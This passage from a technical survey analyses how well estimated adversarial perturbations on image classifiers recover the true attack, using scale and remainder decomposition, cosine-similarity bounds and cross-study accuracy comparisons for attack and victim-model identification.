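The March version includes a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network that the November abstract no longer mentions. The table shows how much SHERLOC reduced the error relative to the prior, over 100 simulated attackers per model. The linear experiment used artificial data, and the others used handwritten digits recorded with a pen.

| Defender's model | Median reduction | Largest reduction | Trials with any reduction |
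|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 99.14% | 99.65% | 91% |
| Logistic regression | 13.35% | 84.56% | 66% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 25.25% | 71.68% | 84% |

With the neural network, a typical inferred attacker was still about three-quarters as far from the true behaviour as the prior was. These figures measure reconstruction, the easier of the two goals. The simulation also favoured the method, because Choi and colleagues drew the true attackers from a distribution centred on the defender's prior, and real attackers may be far from that prior.

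Choi et al. blame the larger number of parameters, the non-linear models, and above all the lack of a formula for the best attack. SHERLOC has to run an attack at every fitting step, and neither that attack nor the observed one is generally the best possible.

The type of budget probably adds to the difficulty. In the logistic and neural experiments, each feature can change by any amount between a lower and an upper limit, and the attacker tries to raise the score of a target class. In logistic regression, that score is linear before the model turns it into a probability, so the best attack moves every feature to one of its limits, as FGSM does. This attack reveals the sign of each weight but not its size, and only one of each feature's two limits. Small changes to the assumed weights usually leave the predicted attack unchanged, so the fitting procedure has no indication of how to adjust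 them.

PGD on a deep network would cause a further problem. SHERLOC evaluates a candidate attacker by the distance between her predicted perturbation and the observed one, but PGD can produce almost perpendicular perturbations from different random starts. Two such perturbations of equal length are about √2 times that length apart. The true attacker with a different random start would then fit worse than an attacker who did nothing, whose distance would be the length of δ. A version for deep networks would have to compare something other than the pixels, or average over random starts.

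Recovering the attacker's knowledge in full is also impossible for large networks. A ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, over a hundred times the number of values in a perturbation of its usual input. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing from a short list of known networks. Their success does not contradict the theorem, under which the attacker may believe in any linear model. Such a list is strong prior knowledge, and it helps only if the attacker's model is on it.

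How much the perturbation reveals may also depend on how the attacker trained her network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that perturbations computed on ordinary networks exploit narrow cues, such as feather textures and patches of background in one example, and so tend to be specific to the network. Adversarially trained networks rely more on general object features, and attacks computed on them transfer more easily to other models. The evidence for this mechanism comes from inspecting heat maps, but the mechanism is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained victim models were harder to identify. An attacker who computes δ on such a network may therefore get an attack that works on more targets and reveals less about its origin.

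## How estimated perturbations differ from true ones

An estimated perturbation can go wrong in two ways. It can contain too little or too much of the real attack, and it can contain changes that the attacker never made. A short formula separates the two:

δ̂ = aδ + r

The number a is the scale, and r is a remainder at right angles to δ, which means that multiplying r and δ entry by entry gives products that add up to zero. Only one value of a makes this work:

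a = (δ̂ · δ) / ‖δ‖²

If a is below 1, the estimate has missed part of the attack. If a is above 1, it exaggerates the attack.

In a four-pixel example, measured in brightness levels, the true perturbation is δ = (8, −8, 8, −8) and the estimate is δ̂ = (6, −2, 5, −7). Their inner product is 160 and ‖δ‖² is 256, so a = 160/256 = 0.625. The estimate is therefore the sum of aδ = (5, −5, 5, −5) and r = (1, 3, 0, −2).

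Because r and δ are at right angles, their contributions to the error add up by Pythagoras's theorem. If q is the relative error, ‖δ̂ − δ‖ / ‖δ‖, then

q² = (1 − a)² + (‖r‖ / ‖δ‖)²

In the example this is 0.141 + 0.055, so q is 0.44, and most of the error comes from the missing part of the attack.

### Why the scale is usually too small

Liao and colleagues fitted a line to the estimated and true changes. Its slope is nearly a direct measure of *a*, because a least-squares line through the origin has slope *a*. The slope was below 1 for their pixel-trained denoiser and above 1 for their output-trained one.

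Uncertainty makes the scale a less than 1. Suppose an attack is known to have moved a pixel by 8 levels, up or down, and the received image makes an upward move 75% likely. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is +4, the probability-weighted average of the two possibilities, and over many such pixels a comes to 0.25. The estimate with the smallest expected absolute error is the likelier value, +8, which gives a = 0.5. Scaling up either estimate would not reduce its expected error, because it would enlarge the wrong guesses as well as the right ones.

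The remainder can contain image content that the estimator failed to reproduce, artefacts such as JPEG block boundaries, and patterns that training added. An experimenter can isolate some of this by running the estimator on the clean image, where δ is zero and any nonzero output is therefore an error. Gong and colleagues included this case in their test with partial perturbations but did not split their estimates into a scale and a remainder.

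### From relative error to direction

A small enough error guarantees that an estimate points roughly the right way. Picture δ as an arrow. An estimate with relative error q ends on a sphere of radius q‖δ‖ around the arrow's tip. If q is below 1, the arrow that leans furthest from δ while still reaching the sphere just touches it, at an angle whose sine is q. The cosine similarity between δ̂ and δ is therefore at least

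√(1 − q²)

For the four-pixel example this gives 0.90, and the actual similarity is 0.94. Once q reaches 1 the guarantee disappears, since estimates of 2δ and zero both have q = 1.

For one set of PGD examples, Gong and colleagues give an average error of 11.73 for CDD-RED and an average perturbation length of 20.60. Dividing the error by the length gives q = 0.57, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. But the bound applies to each image separately, so these averages only illustrate it. Two images with perturbation lengths of 35 and 6.2 and errors of 15 and 8.46, respectively, would have the same averages, but the bound would guarantee a similarity of at least 0.90 for the first and give no guarantee for the second.

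Gong and colleagues do not report the cosine similarity between their estimates and the true perturbations, and neither do the other studies that train an estimator. Cosine similarity would be the most useful single addition to their results because it ignores scale, so it can distinguish an estimate that is too small from one that points in the wrong direction.

The similarity between an estimated perturbation and the true one needs a baseline to be interpretable. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) compares perturbations that different attack algorithms computed for the same image, after averaging to remove noise. The contour parts of these perturbations, isolated with pixel-level labels, had average similarities between 0.43 and 0.64. Without averaging, the similarity can be far lower. Liu and Wei ran PGD twice against the same diffusion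 purifier, with a different fixed set of random draws each time, and the two perturbations had a correlation of only 0.08. A similarity of 0.5 between a single perturbation and its estimate would therefore be strong evidence of recovery. But if the estimator smooths its output, some of that similarity could come from features that any attack on the image would share.

### Other differences to look for

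The easiest check is to compare the sizes ‖δ̂‖ and ‖δ‖, which Gong and colleagues did by feeding their denoisers known fractions of each attack. For diffusion purifiers, the published distances give a minimum for the average ‖δ̂‖. In Liu and Wei's main CIFAR-10 test, the purified image was on average 3.64 from the clean one and the attacked image 1.08, so the purified and attacked images were at least 2.56 apart on average. The average residual was therefore at least about 2.4 times as long as the average perturbation. Length alone does not determine a, since a long residual can contain very little of the attack.

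Estimated perturbations can also exceed the attack's budget, which limits the change to any one value. The same subtraction shows this for Liu and Wei's images. The largest change from the clean image averaged 0.316 in the purified images and 0.031 in the attacked ones, so the largest value in the residual averaged at least 0.285, about nine times the budget of 8/255. Denoised smoothing must also have exceeded the budget in Gong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Its average error was 4.50 and no perturbation within the budget could be longer than 1.74, so its estimates had an average length of at least 2.76.

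A defender who knows the perturbation budget can clip every value of the estimate to it. The true value lies within the budget, so clipping never increases the error at any pixel. Neither study reports this step.

**Loss of discrete values.** An FGSM perturbation is +ε or −ε almost everywhere, while an estimate usually takes many values in between. A defender who knows ε and that the attack was FGSM can keep only the signs of the estimate and set every magnitude to ε. In the four-pixel example, this recovers δ exactly. If a share s of the signs is wrong, the relative error becomes 2√s. The error is therefore 45% when 5% of the signs are wrong, and 100% when 25% are wrong, which is no better than an estimate of zero.

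No study of trained estimators reports the share of correct signs or plots the estimated values to check whether the two peaks remain. Training on absolute error should preserve the peaks better than training on squared error, given the argument about the uncertain pixel.

The discrete values also make the true perturbation an unusually easy benchmark. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) used FGSM budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Anyone with the true δ could read the budget from a single pixel, so part of their 99.4% accuracy on true perturbations was easy to achieve.

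**Sparsity.** A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, but a residual is usually non-zero almost everywhere, because few estimators reproduce a pixel exactly. Souri and colleagues describe both the true perturbations and their residuals as sparse. Their evidence is a handful of pictures, with the residuals multiplied by eight to make them visible. The share of δ̂'s squared length that falls outside the patch would be more informative, but nobody seems to have measured it.

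**Frequency content.** In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) removed parts of true perturbations and tested the effect of what remained. They used wavelets to split PGD perturbations of ImageNet photographs into one low-frequency band and three high-frequency bands, which hold horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The attacked model was a ResNet-152 with 79% accuracy on clean images.

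Removing the broad band raised accuracy under attack to only 2% at a budget of 8 levels and 18% at a budget of 1. Removing any one fine band left accuracy at 2% or less. Removing the broad band and two of the fine ones, which left only diagonal detail, raised it to between 70% and 72%. An estimate that captures only one band of the attack would therefore leave a working attack in the image. This matters for JPEG residuals, which tend to miss the broad part. It is unknown how closely the spectrum of any estimate follows that of the true perturbation.

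### Accuracy across the studies

Most of the studies evaluate their estimates by how well a classifier performs a task with them. The table lists those results in percent, with a dash where a study reports no figure.

| Study | Task | Attacked input | Estimate | True δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goebel and colleagues | 13 classes of attack settings | 92.8 (mean average precision) | – | – |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Clean or one of five attacks | 57.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
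| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | Clean or one of five attacks | 59.4 | 85.5 | 95.7 |
| Gong and colleagues, CDD-RED | Label of the clean image | – | 85.7 | 100 (by definition) |
| Thaker and colleagues, dictionary, MNIST | Norm of the attack | – | 51.9 | – |
| Thaker and colleagues, generator, MNIST | Norm of the attack | – | 83.7 | – |
| Nicholson and Emanuele, JPEG | 17 classes of attack and budget | 54.8 | 85.1 | 99.4 |
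| Joshi and colleagues, *AdvEst* | Attack on speech | 92.2 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| Joshi and colleagues, *Unraveling Adversarial Examples* | Victim among four speech models | 72.3 | – | – |
| Yao and colleagues, PGD ℓ∞ on ResNet9 | Three attributes of the victim | 66.6 | 83.2 | 95.1 |

The rows measure different things, so the middle column is not a ranking of the estimators. The list of classes alone can change the result a great deal. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four weak attacks to their list, accuracy on JPEG residuals fell from 85% to 72% with the same estimator.

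Souri and colleagues' recogniser takes both the attacked image and the residual as input, while Nicholson and Emanuele's takes only the residual. Joint training may also have encoded the correct labels in the estimates of Souri and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues, which could not happen in *AdvEst*.

One could try to correct for difficulty by measuring how much of the gap in accuracy between the attacked input and the true perturbation each estimate closes. JPEG closes 68% of it on average. However, Nicholson and Emanuele's accuracy on attacked images had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across training runs. A baseline one standard deviation higher would reduce the 68% to 50%, and one that much lower would raise it to 76%. Accuracy with the true perturbation isn't a strict upper limit either, since Souri and colleagues' recogniser sometimes did better with the estimate.

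### Four meanings of a good estimate

A good estimate could be any of the following:

- close to δ in pixels
- similar to δ in its effect on the classifier, so that subtracting it restores the clean label and adding it to the clean image reproduces the attacker's label
- good enough for recognising the attack
- good enough for recognising the victim model

An estimate can be close to the true perturbation in pixel values without having the same effect on the classifier. Niu and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each FGSM perturbation, and at a budget of 8 levels the classifier's accuracy rose only from 11% to 17%. If they deleted values by setting them to zero, the result would be the same as subtracting an estimate that had 80% of the values exactly right and zeros for the rest. That estimate would have a = 0.8, a relative error of 45% and a cosine similarity of 0.89, far better than the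 guarantee for CDD-RED.

Pixel error is only loosely connected to the share of clean labels a method restores. On the same photographs attacked with four versions of PGD, Gong and colleagues' denoising-only baseline had a pixel error between 5.94 and 5.99, but it restored from 40% to 61% of the clean labels, depending on the version.

The opposite case is denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10, which restored more than 70% of clean labels with an error much larger than the perturbation.

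Suppose the label changes once an image contains a share g of the attack, and the remainder r has no effect. Subtracting an estimate with scale a then restores the clean label if 1 − a is less than g, and adding it to the clean image reproduces the attacker's label if a is at least g. With a = 0.5, the estimate therefore reproduces the attacker's label but does not restore the clean one when the attack is strong (g = 0.2), and does the opposite when the attack is weak (g = 0.9).

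Some evidence supports treating the remainder r as harmless when it is random. Niu and colleagues found that Gaussian noise had no obvious effect on accuracy. Liu and Wei gradually rotated perturbations of fixed length from random directions towards the direction of a real attack, and for most images the classifier's accuracy dropped abruptly partway. The assumption fails for denoisers trained on labels, because their remainder can push the image towards the right class.

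Even a perfect estimate of the perturbation may not be enough to identify the attack or the victim model's attributes. Given the true perturbations, Souri and colleagues' recogniser missed 28% of the CW ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Given true perturbations from the Square attack, Yao and colleagues' parser identified the victim model's attributes only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Nobody has demonstrated that an attack or its victim model can be recognised from an estimate with a known large pixel error, because the studies of trained recognisers don't report the error. JPEG residuals are the most likely example for attacks. Nicholson and Emanuele's classifier usually recognised ℓ∞ attacks of 2 levels, and JPEG's own errors on a photograph are often larger than that. No such example is known for victim models.

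On Tiny ImageNet, Souri and colleagues' system recognised almost every PGD attack but restored fewer than 40% of the correct labels. For CW ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a ResNet50 labelled 85.0% of the reconstructions correctly, but the recogniser identified only 74.1% of the attacks. If both figures cover the same images, at least 10.9% of them regained the correct label without the attack being recognised.

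**Effect and victim model.** The exact perturbation from a Square attack has the right effect by definition, but it reveals little about the victim's attributes. The effect itself may not identify the victim either, because one perturbation can fool several networks. Gong and colleagues used estimates of PGD attacks on a ResNet50 to attack four other networks, and CDD-RED's estimates succeeded in 77.5% to 90% of cases. Gong and colleagues give no matching figures for the true perturbations, so it is unclear whether the estimates transfer better or worse. There is no known case of an estimate that identifies the victim but has the wrong effect, since Yao and colleagues did not test how their estimates affect a classifier.

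The ℓ∞ version of Square can usually be recognised from a JPEG residual, but even its true perturbation reveals little about the victim model. These two findings come from different studies. No study has shown the reverse, where the victim can be identified from an estimate but the attack cannot. The closest result is that Yao and colleagues' parser, trained on true PGD perturbations, also worked on FGSM ones. This suggests that recognising the victim does not always require telling similar attacks apart.
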